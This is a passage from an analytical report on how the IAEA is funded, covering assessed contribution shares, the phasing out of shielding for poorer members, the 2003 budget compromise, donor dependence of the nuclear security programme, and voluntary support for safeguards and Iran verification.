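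No state of that size still gets the discount. The largest that does is Viet Nam, with a base rate of 0.153% and a total bill of about €640,000. (These amounts again count one dollar as one euro.)

The 120 members with the lowest base rates account for 1.9% of the total, or about €8.5 million. They make up exactly two-thirds of the membership, enough to pass a budget in the General Conference if everyone votes. They could therefore approve spending that other countries would almost entirely pay for, if the Board sent the Conference such a budget. This helps explain why the large payers care so much about the two-thirds rule in the Board.

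### The discount for poorer members

Under the IAEA's 1995 rules, members on a "shielded" list paid half their base rate towards safeguards and did not have to contribute to any real growth in the safeguards budget. The unshielded members paid the rest.

The case for shielding was that inspections mattered less to poor countries than development did, and that few of them had much to inspect. Egypt made a similar argument in 2003, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2003), the minutes of a General Conference committee. Its delegate said that the vast majority of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their commitments, and that most of them would rather see scarce resources spent on development than on "increasingly costly safeguards activities" that a tiny minority had made necessary.

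The obvious reply is that a country with no reactors still benefits when inspectors check its neighbour's. The discount was also based on income, not nuclear activity. South Korea, with its large nuclear industry, appears to have been on the shielded list, while Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no nuclear power plants, were among the countries covering the shortfall.

Shielding cost the other members more when the shielded members had larger economies. If shielded members have a combined base share *s* and get a discount *d*, and unshielded members have a combined base share *u*, each unshielded member pays its base rate multiplied by 1 + (*d* × *s* ÷ *u*). In 2026 the countries once on the list have a combined base share of about 35.1%, and the 32 unshielded members 64.6%. If the half-price rule still applied to all the countries once on the list, the 32 would pay 27% more than their base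 rates for safeguards, or about €30 million extra a year, of which the United States would pay €11.7 million.

More than half of the €30 million would be a discount for China. China's UN rate was only about 2% in 2004, so shielding was a much smaller burden when members agreed to end it, and they could hardly have foreseen how large it would become.

In 2000 the General Conference decided to phase out the discount. The IAEA divided the countries on the shielded list into four categories by national income per head and gave poorer countries more time.

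| Category | Members in 2026 | Combined base share | Phase-out | First year at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8% | 7 years from 2006 | 2012 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.5% | 12 years from 2008 | 2019 |
| 3 | 67 | 26.5% | 17 years from 2008 | 2024 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.3% | 25 years from 2008 | 2032 |

The three members left in category 1 seem to be Greece, Portugal and South Korea, since the other countries the IAEA groups with them joined later. Twenty-three newer members that are not least developed countries also pay the full rate.

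The rate rises in equal annual steps. For category 4, it rises from 50% to 100% over 25 years, or two percentage points a year. The first step came in 2008 and the nineteenth in 2026, bringing the rate to its current 88%.

Shielding has almost disappeared as a financial matter. The 41 countries that still get a discount save about €71,000 a year between them, of which Viet Nam saves nearly half. The United States pays about €27,600 of this, which is why its final share is 25.005% and not 25%. (The IAEA still describes 122 members as "shielded", China among them, though 81 of those now pay their full base rate.)

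### What each side wanted in 2003

Members had tied safeguards to development money even before 2003. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported at the time that the Board settled the financing of both safeguards and technical cooperation in the same week of September 2000. When the two resolutions reached the General Conference, the IAEA recorded a proposal to consider them together because the consensus was so delicate. Under that settlement, the phase-out of shielding was to begin on 1 January 2004.

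The Secretariat's draft budget for 2004 and 2005 proposed raising spending on verification from $89.3 million to $110.9 million by 2005, an increase of 24% in real terms. (The IAEA still budgeted in dollars, and all the amounts here are at 2003 prices.) Part of the reason was the additional protocol, the agreement giving inspectors wider access, which the agency had adopted as a model in 1997. Austria told the 2003 conference that the protocol had added considerably to the agency's safeguards work.

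The draft budget and the 2000 resolution would both raise a shielded country's payments. Paying the full rate on a larger safeguards budget would eventually cost it about two and a half times as much as paying half the rate on the old one. Developing countries had a strong reason to refuse the budget increase unless they got something in return, and together they had enough votes to block it.

In March 2003 the chair of the Board set up a working group open to all members. Its co-chairs were Javier Paulinich, Peru's ambassador, and Max Hughes of Australia. Antonio Núñez of Spain replaced Hughes after he left Vienna in May. The co-chairs soon concluded that members would not agree on the regular budget by itself. Their proposal, put to the Board in July in the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003), therefore covered the budget, shielding, technical cooperation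 and unpaid contributions together.

### The increase in the regular budget

The regular budget would rise from $245.0 million to $270.1 million in 2007, an increase of 10.2% in real terms over four years. More than half of that increase, 6.1%, would come in the first year. Spending on verification would rise by 21.7%, to $108.7 million.

The agreed figures for each programme show what members were willing to pay for. The table's last column gives the agreed increase as a share of the increase the Secretariat requested.

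| Programme, $ million | 2003 level | Request for 2005 | Agreed for 2007 | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 23.3 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 40% |
| Nuclear techniques for development | 27.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 20.8 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 47% |
| Verification | 89.3 | 110.9 | 108.7 | 90% |
| Information services | 17.6 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 90% |
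| Management of technical cooperation | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 127% |
| Policy and general management | 50.9 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 81% |
| Total | 245.0 | 275.1 | 270.1 | 83% |

Verification received 77% of the new money and almost everything the Secretariat had requested for it, but two years later than requested. The two programmes closest to developing countries' interests, nuclear techniques ($2.3 million) and management of technical cooperation ($0.3 million), received their full requests or slightly more, although the sums were small. Safety and security had no similar group of countries behind it and received under half of its request, less than two years after the attacks of September 2001.

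Both sides also wrote principles into the deal. Members accepted that safeguards had to be credible and that members should provide "the minimum resources necessary" for this. In return, the Secretariat had to keep members' costs down and review how inspectors worked. The package also called for balance between promoting nuclear technology and the agency's other statutory work, a standing demand of the Group of 77.

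Members knew that even the larger budget would not cover everything. They told the Secretariat to carry out as many as possible of the "core activities unfunded in the regular budget" while the increase was being phased in. The agency was already planning for unfunded activities, which now total €187.6 million, in the one period when its compulsory budget was growing quickly.

### What developing countries obtained

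Developing countries had already agreed to give up shielding in 2000, so they did not trade it for development money in the 2003 deal. In 2003 they won a delay, which moved the start of the phase-out from 2004 to 2006 for category 1 and to 2008 for everyone else.

It also treated any Group of 77 country in category 1 as a category 2 country. The conference then adopted this change, as the IAEA's *Résolutions et autres décisions de la Conférence générale* (2004) records. Under the original timetable, such a country would have paid the full rate from 2010, but it now had until 2019. Countries in the two poorest categories gained four years.

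The delay raised costs for the unshielded members, which were the countries that most wanted stronger safeguards. If the 1995 rule stayed in force until the phase-out began, shielded countries did not have to contribute to real growth in the safeguards budget, and the rest had to pay nearly all of it. That growth totalled about $62 million from 2004 to 2007, the first four years of the expansion.

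Under the package's terms on technical cooperation, members would take growth and price increases in the regular budget into account when negotiating the voluntary fund's target from 2005 onwards. The Secretariat was to look harder for donors for projects that the Board had approved but had no money for. The package also suspended "assessed programme costs", a charge on countries that receive projects, for 2004. The principle that recipients should contribute survived, and the plan for 2026 still counts on €2.0 million from them.

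Countries in debt to the agency got up to ten years, instead of five, to pay off their arrears under a payment plan. This could help them regain their vote, but the Netherlands did not want a payment plan to restore the vote automatically, and Germany said that only countries keeping up with their payments should have it back.

The bargain was firmer on safeguards than on technical cooperation. The safeguards increase went into the compulsory budget. For technical cooperation, developing countries got a promise to negotiate about a voluntary fund, and the text restated that contributions to it were voluntary. Only the delay in ending shielding gave them savings that no donor could take back.

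### Who pushed and who gave way

The co-chairmen called their proposal a "very delicately balanced compromise". They reported that one member had reservations about parts of it but did not say which. The Board approved the whole package without a vote on 18 July 2003, and two months later the General Conference adopted the parts that needed its consent.

The Group of 77 clearly shaped the result, as its special treatment in category 1 shows. In the electronic file of the co-chairmen's report, the table with the four-year increase also carries the bookmark "G77 Position (3b)". The label is thin evidence, but it suggests that the table began as the group's offer or as a response to it. If so, developing countries set the pace of the safeguards increase more than they resisted it.

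The American role is harder to establish, because the co-chairmen did not record what individual governments wanted. The outcome was close to the old American position that money for safeguards should not count as real growth. The United States also took on the largest share of the $25.1 million increase, at least a quarter, or $6.3 million a year by 2007. It therefore probably supported the deal, but this does not show that it led the negotiations.

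Other large payers accepted the new budget without enthusiasm. Japan welcomed the money for safeguards but told the conference that the Secretariat should still aim for zero nominal growth. It also complained that other countries were not paying their shares of the technical cooperation fund. Japan had always paid its own share in full, but said it would have to review this policy unless things improved. Switzerland agreed with Japan and regretted some of the decisions behind the budget, but accepted it.

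Nobody has repeated the bargain because the large payers can no longer offer much of the same kind. In 2003 they could offer to postpone a cost that developing countries were about to face. All but 41 of the poorest members now pay that cost, and those 41 together have only €71,000 a year at stake. A new deal would have to offer something else, most obviously money for technical cooperation.

### The United States at 25% and China at 19%

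Ten countries owe 73% of the assessed contributions for 2026.

| Member | Share of the total | € million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.005% | 109.8 |
| China | 19.242% | 84.5 |
| Japan | 6.667% | 29.3 |
| Germany | 5.475% | 24.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.839% | 16.9 |
| France | 3.711% | 16.3 |
| Italy | 2.706% | 11.9 |
| Canada | 2.447% | 10.7 |
| South Korea | 2.260% | 9.9 |
| Russia | 2.015% | 8.8 |

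The American bill is €94.5 million plus $15.3 million and the Chinese bill is €72.7 million plus $11.7 million, which together make up 44% of the total. The Korea Times column on the agency's cash shortage rounds this share to 45% and puts the combined amount at roughly $250 million. One year's contributions from the two countries would reach that sum only if a euro cost about $1.33. Both countries have also been paying late, so the agency's cash position now depends heavily on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

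The UN lowered its ceiling from 25% to 22% in late 2000, after years of American pressure. The IAEA's rate did not automatically fall with it. Under principles that the General Conference adopted in 1959 and amended in 1977, the coefficient that adjusts other members' rates does not apply to the largest payer. The Secretariat enters 25% for the United States where the UN scale has 22%, and it gives no reason for the difference in its explanation of the 2026 scale.

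Those three percentage points cost the United States about €13.2 million a year. If it paid 22%, the coefficient would be almost exactly 1, and the bills of the 158 members in the middle of the scale would rise by 4%. China would pay €3.4 million more and Japan €1.2 million more. Nearly every other member therefore has a reason to keep the US rate as it is, and because the rate is a financial question, 61 of them could block a change.

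It is less clear why Washington has put up with this. Three reasons are plausible, though they are inferred from the timing. Three months before the UN ceiling came down, the United States had obtained a different kind of relief through the agreement to end shielding, which would reduce its share of safeguards costs. American politicians also tended to treat the agency more kindly than the UN, as they had in the Helms–Biden agreement. Finally, an American campaign for a lower rate would have put at risk the safeguards increase that members were negotiating in 2003.

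When China's share rises, most other members benefit because their shares fall, but the United States does not because its rate is fixed at 25%. China's UN rate rose from 15.254% for 2022 to 2024 to 20.004% for 2025 to 2027. The IAEA applies the UN rates a year late, so the increase took effect there in 2026, the same year that members froze the budget, and added roughly €20 million to China's contribution. Japan's UN rate fell from 8.033% to 6.930% between the same two scales, so with the budget frozen, its contribution fell in cash terms.

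China's bill is now larger than those of Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy combined, and only slightly smaller than that of the 27 EU members, who together owe 21.4%. The seventeen countries that Findlay listed in the Geneva Group still owe 63%, but China, the second-largest payer, is not one of them and negotiates alongside the Group of 77. In 2003, rich countries generally paid for safeguards and developing countries generally had a discount. Today China, which sides with the developing countries, pays €33.2 million for safeguards, more than any member except the United States. Each 1% that its negotiating partners want to add to the regular budget costs it about €0.8 million.

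The next UN scale starts in 2028 and would first affect IAEA bills in 2029. If China's UN rate rose by another two percentage points, it would reach the 22% ceiling and equal the United States' rate. The IAEA's method assumes that only one member has the highest UN rate, so the General Conference would have to decide whether China should also pay 25% or the United States should stop paying it.

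## Nuclear security as a programme paid for by donors

In the 2003 budget deal, members gave nuclear safety and security less than half the increase the Secretariat had requested. The agency's security work grew anyway, because a group of governments had already begun to pay for it separately. In its 2026 budget, the IAEA puts the cost of the nuclear security programme at €50.3 million. The regular budget provides €7.3 million, and the agency has to ask donors for the other €43.0 million, or 85%.

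### The Nuclear Security Fund

The agency had run occasional training courses on protecting nuclear material since the 1970s, according to a resolution in the US House of Representatives. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried more about terrorists stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a reactor. In 2002 the Board approved the IAEA's first comprehensive plan against nuclear terrorism, and the agency set up the Nuclear Security Fund to hold donors' contributions. By 2005 donors had given it $36.7 million, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

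The programme helps countries that ask. Staff write security guidance, train regulators and border officers, lend radiation detectors and advise on protecting large public events such as football tournaments. They also send teams of foreign experts to check how a country protects its nuclear sites, and had done so 108 times by December 2024. Countries don't have to follow the advice.

About 50 countries took part in four US-initiated Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. Pledges made there raised the funding and status of the agency's security office, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The programme still depends on donors about as much as it did twenty years ago. The 2018 figures below come from GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019), and the earlier ones from a 2013 GAO report.

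| Year | Regular budget | Donors | Donors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2005 | | | 89% |
| 2011 | $5.3 million | $25.0 million, received | 82.5% |
| 2018 | $6.9 million | $25.2 million, to be raised | 78% |
| 2026 | €7.3 million | €43.0 million, to be raised | 85% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, since the agency may not raise everything it asks for. The regular budget figures are more certain. Nuclear security received 1.6% of that budget in 2018 and receives 1.7% in 2026. The regular budget covers about two-thirds of the planned cost of the agency's other nuclear safety and security work, excluding technical cooperation projects.

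### What comes in and what goes out

In its annual nuclear security review, the IAEA reports how much of the Fund it allots to activities and what percentage of that amount it spends. The spending figures for years before 2024 are calculated from those amounts and percentages.

| Year | Allotted, € million | Spent, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | |
| 2020 | 94 | about 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | about 25 |
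| 2022 | 20 | about 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | about 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 33 |

Allotments vary widely from year to year, but spending has risen every year since 2020, when the pandemic stopped most in-person events. The agency carries money over from one year to the next, which lets it smooth out uneven giving. At the end of 2024 it held €67 million in reserve, about two years' spending. The €43.0 million in the 2026 plan, if fully raised, would be 30% more than the Fund spent in 2024.

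Allotments are a poor guide to what donors gave, because the agency can allot the same money again if it doesn't spend it the first time. The figures for what donors gave also conflict. The IAEA reports that donors gave €3.9 million in 2024 without tying it to specific activities, and that this was 9% of contributions to the Fund. That implies a total of about €43 million, up from about €25 million in 2023 by the same calculation. But the agency's audited accounts show contributions to the Fund falling by €4.2 million in 2024. The two documents may differ because they count multi-year gifts at different times.

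### The donors

Since 2002, 48 member states, the EU, and various companies and other organisations have contributed to the Fund. Only 25 of those states gave anything between 2020 and 2024. Contributions have ranged from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million, according to *Contributions*, a page on the IAEA's website that lists recent donors but not how much each gave.

This makes it impossible to use the agency's public lists to rank donors by share. GAO named the United States as a leading source of voluntary money, and three US bodies pay into the Fund: the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The United States gave the IAEA $211.5 million in 2022 for all purposes, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. About $105 million of that would have been its 25% share of the regular budget. The other $107 million or so was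 far more than the Fund spent that year, so most of it must have gone to other programmes.

The EU has given nearly €67 million since 2003, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), or about €3 million a year on average. This doesn't include what its member countries give on their own. Its latest contribution is €7.2 million for 2024 to 2027, or €1.8 million a year. The EU therefore appears to be giving less than it used to, though in the same statement it called on "other donors to step up their support". It is discussing its next contribution with the agency.

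The donors include non-Western states. China, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates gave in 2024, and Russia gave in 2023 but not in 2024. Sixteen of the 38 donors in 2024 were non-governmental. Until recently, most money from these donors came from organisations that paid for exhibition space at the agency's conferences.

### How a pledge becomes an activity

The Secretariat starts from the Nuclear Security Plan, which the Board approves every four years, and the two-year programme and budget. The plan describes the programme's tasks, and the budget gives the cost and the part that is unfunded. Many countries also agree with the agency on an individual plan that lists the weak points in their own security. The Secretariat presents unfunded projects to possible donors individually or in joint meetings.

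Donors sign contribution agreements with the agency, and these can limit the money to a topic, a country or a period. One Canadian agreement, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, covers small modular reactors, the transport of radioactive material and cyberattacks on nuclear facilities. The EU's €7.2 million is for training and other support worldwide, help for Ukraine, and a fellowship programme for women in nuclear fields. Officials from another country told GAO that it had given $8 million over four years for projects in countries it specified, such as securing radioactive material in hospitals.

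The agency has to match its nuclear security work to the conditions donors set. Suppose a donor gives €2 million to protect radioactive sources in hospitals in three countries. If a fourth country asks for the same help, the agency needs another donor, even if some of the €2 million is left over. The agency can also combine gifts with overlapping purposes. In 2024 it paid for 49% of its nuclear security events with money from more than one source, up from 31% in 2023.

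Donors also help cover the agency's overheads through the programme support charge, a percentage of voluntary contributions that the IAEA takes to help pay for administration such as hiring, purchasing and accounting. According to the EU, 68% of the money from the charge goes to the major programme for policy, management and administration, and the rest goes to the other five major programmes. The EU has noted a gap between what the agency collects through the charge and what it spends from it, and wants the agency to bring spending into line with income.

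The charge doesn't cover the full cost of running a donor's project. IAEA officials told GAO that donors' contributions could pay only for direct assistance to countries, not for support costs. The regular budget has traditionally paid core staff salaries instead. In the 2026 plan, each euro from the regular budget has to support almost six euros of work that donors may or may not fund.

The agency reports to each donor on how it used that donor's money. It does not share these reports with other donors, and it writes separate ones for the three US bodies. GAO found that the nuclear security division had two full-time staff working on its reports. Some diplomats still complained that they couldn't tell how the division used their countries' contributions.

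### Short contracts and short plans

GAO has criticised this way of funding the programme in three reports over fourteen years. In 2013 the director of the IAEA's nuclear security office told GAO that donors' conditions limited its ability to set its own priorities. GAO added that the IAEA had never assessed the programme's needs beyond the two-year budget, and recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA on such an assessment. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds* reports that GAO also recommended examining whether voluntary money was enough to meet those needs. The State Department disagreed with the recommendation and did not carry it out.

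By 2019, GAO had more detail on how dependence on donors affected staffing in the nuclear security division. Donors' money generally paid for posts designed to last two or three years. People in these posts tended to look for regular-budget jobs elsewhere in the agency, taking their experience with them. The division also found it harder to recruit. Some donors paid for their own nationals to work there as "cost-free" experts, whose skills were not always the ones the division needed.

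Several outside experts told GAO that the division favoured short projects over lasting improvements and neglected to follow up its earlier work. IAEA officials rejected the criticism about follow-up, but agreed that the agency could not rely on voluntary contributions in the long term.

Much of this evidence comes from IAEA officials, who have an obvious interest in getting more money with fewer conditions. American officials accepted that short contracts did harm, but said the division could do more to interest donors in long-term work. GAO also found weaknesses that donors had not caused. For example, the division's performance measures had no targets or baselines, so it could count the countries that had improved their security on its advice but not judge whether the number was good.

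The problem of temporary posts extends beyond nuclear security. The cost of salaries and benefits across the agency rose by €50.5 million, or 14.6%, in 2024, and the IAEA named an increase in donor-funded posts as one of the main reasons.

IAEA officials and outside experts suggested two ways to make nuclear security funding steadier within the existing limits. The agency could put a fixed percentage of every contribution into a pool with no conditions. A 10% levy on the €33 million that the Fund spent in 2024 would have raised €3.3 million, nearly as much as donors gave that year without tying it to specific activities. But a donor whose parliament has approved money for one purpose might not be free to accept this. The agency could also move some regular funding from nuclear safety to nuclear security and replace it with donors' money, but nuclear safety would then depend on donors for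 that amount.

In 2019 GAO recommended that the State Department analyse such options with the IAEA and other members, and this time the department agreed. In the 2026 budget, donors still fund a larger share of the programme than the 78% GAO criticised in 2019.

### The dispute over the regular budget

Putting the whole nuclear security programme in the regular budget would be the simplest way to end its dependence on donors. GAO interviewed officials from 12 member states in 2019 and found that some governments strongly objected to this. GAO's account of their reasons comes partly from American officials and others who disagreed with them, so those governments might explain their objections differently.

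The main objection is that nuclear security is each country's own business. The agency accepts the premise, and its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) states that the responsibility "rests entirely with that State". The Statute doesn't mention nuclear security either. Officials from countries that had once questioned the agency's legal authority told GAO that the matter was settled, but they still wanted the agency to stick to core work such as the physical protection of nuclear sites and stay out of newer fields such as cybersecurity.

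Supporters of funding nuclear security from the regular budget answer that stolen material can cross borders and that sabotage in one country can affect its neighbours. National responsibility for security is also not enough reason to leave the work to donors, because countries are responsible for the safety of their own reactors too, and members let the regular budget cover most of the agency's safety work.

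Some developing countries also worry that the agency could require them to follow its security guidance before they get help with civilian nuclear projects. Some think nuclear security competes for money that could go to technical cooperation, and American officials told GAO that the Group of 77 generally pressed for more spending on technical cooperation programmes. Countries left out of the summits resented being asked to carry on work that some 50 governments had agreed without them. Many of GAO's interviewees also thought that states without nuclear weapons were resisting security work to protest against slow progress on disarmament.

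The cost itself should worry most developing countries much less. Adding the €43.0 million would increase the regular budget by 9.7%, and members would share the extra cost roughly as follows.

| Members | Extra cost a year, € million |
|---|---|
| United States | 10.8 |
| The 27 EU countries | 9.2 |
| China | 8.3 |
| Japan | 2.9 |
| The 120 members with the lowest rates | 0.8 |

The 120 members would pay about €7,000 each on average, assuming the budget is allowed to grow. If members kept it at €442.1 million, the agency would have to cut €43.0 million from other work, which is more than it spends from the regular budget on managing technical cooperation (€31.1 million). Developing countries would then have good reason to see nuclear security as competing for funds with the work they value.

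### Why donors keep the ceiling

In its May 2026 statement accepting the frozen budget, the EU called the agency's nuclear security work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". The United States has also argued for funding more of this work from the regular budget, although its policy since 1981 has been to oppose real growth in the budgets of all international organisations.

A government can consistently support the budget ceiling and ask for more regular funding for nuclear security, since members could give security a larger share of a fixed total. But the money would have to come from other programmes, and the members that value those programmes would have to agree.

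Donors also have little to gain financially from moving the programme into the regular budget. Of the ten largest payers to that budget, all except Russia gave to the Fund in 2024, and those nine already owe 71% of the regular budget. As a group, they could therefore pass on at most 29% of the cost to other members. An individual donor might save more, but the group would lose control over what the money is for and the right to stop paying. The Korea Times column on the agency's finances describes how some governments held down the regular budget regardless of real costs and paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

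The government budgets that the money comes from may matter too. Canada's contribution comes from a programme for reducing weapons threats, and part of the American money comes from an agency of the energy department. Officials who run such budgets can justify spending on nuclear security to their ministers. They would find it harder to justify a general increase in the IAEA's budget, because some of it would go to work outside their remit.

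### Testing whether donors set the priorities

Donors have limited control over how the agency spends their money. The agency gives security assistance only to countries that ask for it, so a donor can't pay it to inspect the guards at a reactor in a country that doesn't want the visit. The Board also approves the plan that governs the work.

Donors can choose among many tasks in the IAEA's nuclear security plan because the plan doesn't rank them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the plan for 2018 to 2021 and found that it called for the agency to work in a prioritised manner without explaining how. The budget for 2018 and 2019 set two criteria, but they were so broad that 12 of the programme's 13 projects met at least one. IAEA officials told GAO that they didn't rank activities because member states disagreed about priorities. They answered requests as they came in,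 depending on the money available and the conditions attached to it. In its 2025 report the IAEA still described its activities as undertaken "in a prioritized manner within available resources".

The best evidence that donors' choices matter comes from the IAEA's own account of its unfunded projects. In January 2025 the agency had a list of nuclear security activities that it had presented to donors but could not yet carry out. It says donors' conditions prevented it from using existing contributions to pay for them. At the end of 2024 it held €67 million in the Nuclear Security Fund, and more than 90% of that year's contributions were tied to specific activities.

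The agency attributes the large allotment of 2023 partly to donors' interest in the new training centre at Seibersdorf, and non-governmental donors have pledged specialised equipment for the centre. By 2025 it hosted more than half of the agency's international training events on nuclear security, according to the European Union. Like the laboratories that the agency renovated at the same site, the centre gave donors something visible to pay for. It also met a demand for training, so its popularity with donors doesn't prove that they diverted the agency from more urgent work.

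In 2024 the Fund's spending on writing guidance rose by more than 120%, on education and training by over 60%, on nuclear forensics (tracing where seized material came from) by almost 50%, and on securing radioactive sources by over 30%. The IAEA says that these increases reflect priorities that member states identified in their individual plans. The figures don't show whether donors followed those priorities or the agency expanded the parts of the plans that donors were willing to fund.

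A proper test would compare the amount the agency sought for each task in the Nuclear Security Plan with the amount it received and who gave it. The donor reports that could help are confidential, and GAO did not get to see them either. Public records can also be misleading. The Canadian government's register lists the Nuclear Security Fund as the recipient of a grant for monitoring Iran's nuclear commitments, which is safeguards work, though this may be a mistake in the register. Even complete accounts would show only which tasks donors had passed over, not whether those were the more important ones, because the plan doesn't rank its tasks by importance.

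## Safeguards, support programmes and the cost of inspecting Iran

Countries are free to ignore the IAEA's advice on nuclear security, but they can't lawfully turn away its safeguards inspectors. Almost every country has an agreement that obliges it to let the agency check its nuclear material, and obliges the agency to do the checking. Members pay for most of this work through the regular budget. For 2026 the IAEA has €151.1 million of regular money for what it calls safeguards implementation, and needs to raise another €44.7 million from donors. The donors' part is 23% of the total, compared with 85% for nuclear security. (These figures leave out the safeguards department's management costs and a separate line for special tasks in Iran and North Korea.)

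### Which parts of the work donors pay for

Donors' share varies greatly from one kind of safeguards work to another. The figures below are for 2026, in € million.

| Part of the work | Regular budget | To be raised | Share to be raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and country evaluations | 68.6 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Instruments and cameras | 25.0 | 8.7 | 26% |
| Computer systems | 18.2 | 7.8 | 30% |
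| Analysis of information, including satellite images | 14.4 | 5.2 | 27% |
| Analysis of samples | 12.6 | 3.4 | 21% |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 7.0 | 42% |
| Special projects and capital spending | 2.9 | 11.1 | 79% |

The IAEA needs almost no donor money for inspections. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), it pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from the regular budget, on the grounds that it can't rely on voluntary money for its core duties. The €1.4 million in the first row is an exception, for checks at facilities that countries with nuclear weapons have offered for inspection.

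The rule protects inspections if donors lose interest, but it also means a frozen budget limits the number of inspectors. A government that wants more inspections can pay for cameras, software or a temporary analyst in Vienna, but not for another inspector. Inflation tightens this limit. IAEA officials told GAO that the agency's purchasing power fell by 11% between July 2021 and October 2022. The Secretariat calculated that it needed a 9.9% price adjustment to keep the 2023 budget level in real terms, but members approved only 4.9%.

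The IAEA relies on donors for some things that inspectors can hardly do without. For 2026 it seeks €7.5 million from donors to provide and maintain instruments, and €5.2 million for computer infrastructure and for keeping systems running in an emergency. The regular budget includes €1.0 million to train officials in member states, who keep the national records that inspectors check, but this training needs €3.6 million more.

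Donors may not give that much. The agency seeks €51.3 million for the whole verification programme for 2026, but in 2022 donors gave only $27.4 million in cash for safeguards. Emil Ilgar reported for the news agency Trend that the agency spent €29.8 million of donors' money on safeguards in 2016, so 2022 does not seem to have been an unusually poor year. Donors also give equipment and services, but the agency doesn't track the value of most of these, so it is hard to say how much of the gap they fill.

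### National support programmes

Most voluntary help for safeguards comes through national support programmes, in which a government offers the agency money, equipment or expertise. The United States set up the first in 1977. Inspectors needed new instruments and methods, but members thought the agency should carry out inspections and leave research to governments. The IAEA's page *Member States Support Programmes* now lists 24 active programmes. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway started theirs between 2021 and 2023, the first new ones since 2013.

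Australia's programme lets the agency use two laboratories to analyse samples, and Germany's programme trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants. In 2022 governments also paid for 35 "cost-free" experts and 24 junior professional officers in the safeguards department. Their work included training, fuel-cycle analysis and data evaluation.

According to GAO, the programmes had 410 active tasks in 2022. The United States had 105, followed by the European Commission with 35, France with 29, the United Kingdom with 28 and Japan with 26. Russia had 12 and China three. A task can be anything from a training course to ten years of engineering, so these numbers are a better guide to who takes part than to how much each gives.

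### Who proposes, who chooses and who pays

The American programme is the largest, and its procedure has four steps:

1. Every two years the IAEA's safeguards department lists the capabilities it lacks and draws up plans for obtaining them.
2. It sends a request for a particular task to the programme it thinks can best carry it out. It can even name the American laboratory it would prefer.
3. In Washington, an interagency committee decides whether to accept the task and approves the money. The energy department chairs it, and the State Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have seats.
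4. A project office at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, manages the work from day to day.

The agency therefore proposes the work, and the United States decides which proposals to accept and pays for them. But agency officials frame their requests according to what they know of each government's interests, priorities and resources, so a need that interests no donor may never become a request. The number of requests the committee accepts would therefore be a poor measure of American influence.

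Research that a donor has already funded can also lead the IAEA to ask that donor for equipment. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system to check cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants without an inspector present. Two American national laboratories developed methods of analysis with US research money. The agency saw the results and in 2013 formally asked the American programme for a prototype, which it received in February 2022. By the time of the request, the United States had already shaped and paid for much of the solution.

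The United States gave $30.7 million for IAEA safeguards in 2022, on top of its share of the regular budget. It gave $17.6 million of this in cash, which was 64% of all the cash that donors gave for safeguards that year.

The American energy department spent a further $103.4 million on work at home and abroad that helps safeguards indirectly, such as research at its own laboratories, training for other countries and advice to reactor designers. None of this money passes through the IAEA. The United States sets the priorities for this research, which gives it a say in which tools exist for inspectors to use, although the IAEA decides whether to adopt them.

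### The Seibersdorf laboratories and worn-out equipment

The agency's safeguards laboratory at Seibersdorf has one section that measures the composition of nuclear material and another that looks for traces of undeclared work in environmental samples, such as dust. The laboratory also coordinates a network of laboratories in member states that analyse samples for the agency.

The new building for nuclear material, which opened in 2013, solved only part of the problem that had alarmed visitors to the old site. The laboratory's running costs also rise when prices go up or inspectors send more samples. Its electricity bill more than doubled in 2022. The number of samples rose by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, and the IAEA expects it to keep rising.

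Instruments wear out faster than buildings. From 2026 to 2035 the agency expects to need €93.2 million, or about €9.3 million a year, to replace its most important safeguards equipment, including surveillance systems, data centres, hand-held detectors and the laboratory's mass spectrometers, which measure the composition of samples. The regular budget provides none of the €13.8 million needed for 2026 and 2027. The most urgent purchases are portable radiation detectors and one mass spectrometer. Donors that have just paid for a new laboratory may not expect to be asked for money to replace equipment a few years later.

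The capital part of the regular budget provides only €1.0 million a year for safeguards. All of it goes towards equipment for a plant that Japan is building at Rokkasho to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. The agency needs €5.7 million for the plant in 2026 and 2027, and is €3.6 million short. It has to install its monitoring systems before the plant opens, which Japan expects around the end of 2027. If donors give the money late, the agency will have to take it from other work or start inspecting the plant without all the equipment it planned.

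Donors also helped pay for MOSAIC, a large project to modernise the safeguards department's information technology. The project was one reason donor-funded spending rose in 2016. Ten years later the department still seeks 30% of its computing costs from donors, although most of these costs recur every year.

### How the bill for Iran grew

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear activities. The IAEA agreed to check that Iran kept to it, a large new task that its regular budget had not included. The IAEA estimated that the work would cost €5.5 million up to June 2015. It could find about €0.5 million by postponing other activities and moving staff, and had another €0.4 million from earlier donations. It had to ask donors for the remaining €4.6 million.

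The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* put the extra cost of the interim agreement at $12 million a year. The United States, which had negotiated the agreement, contributed about $1.8 million, or 15%, a smaller share than it paid of the regular budget.

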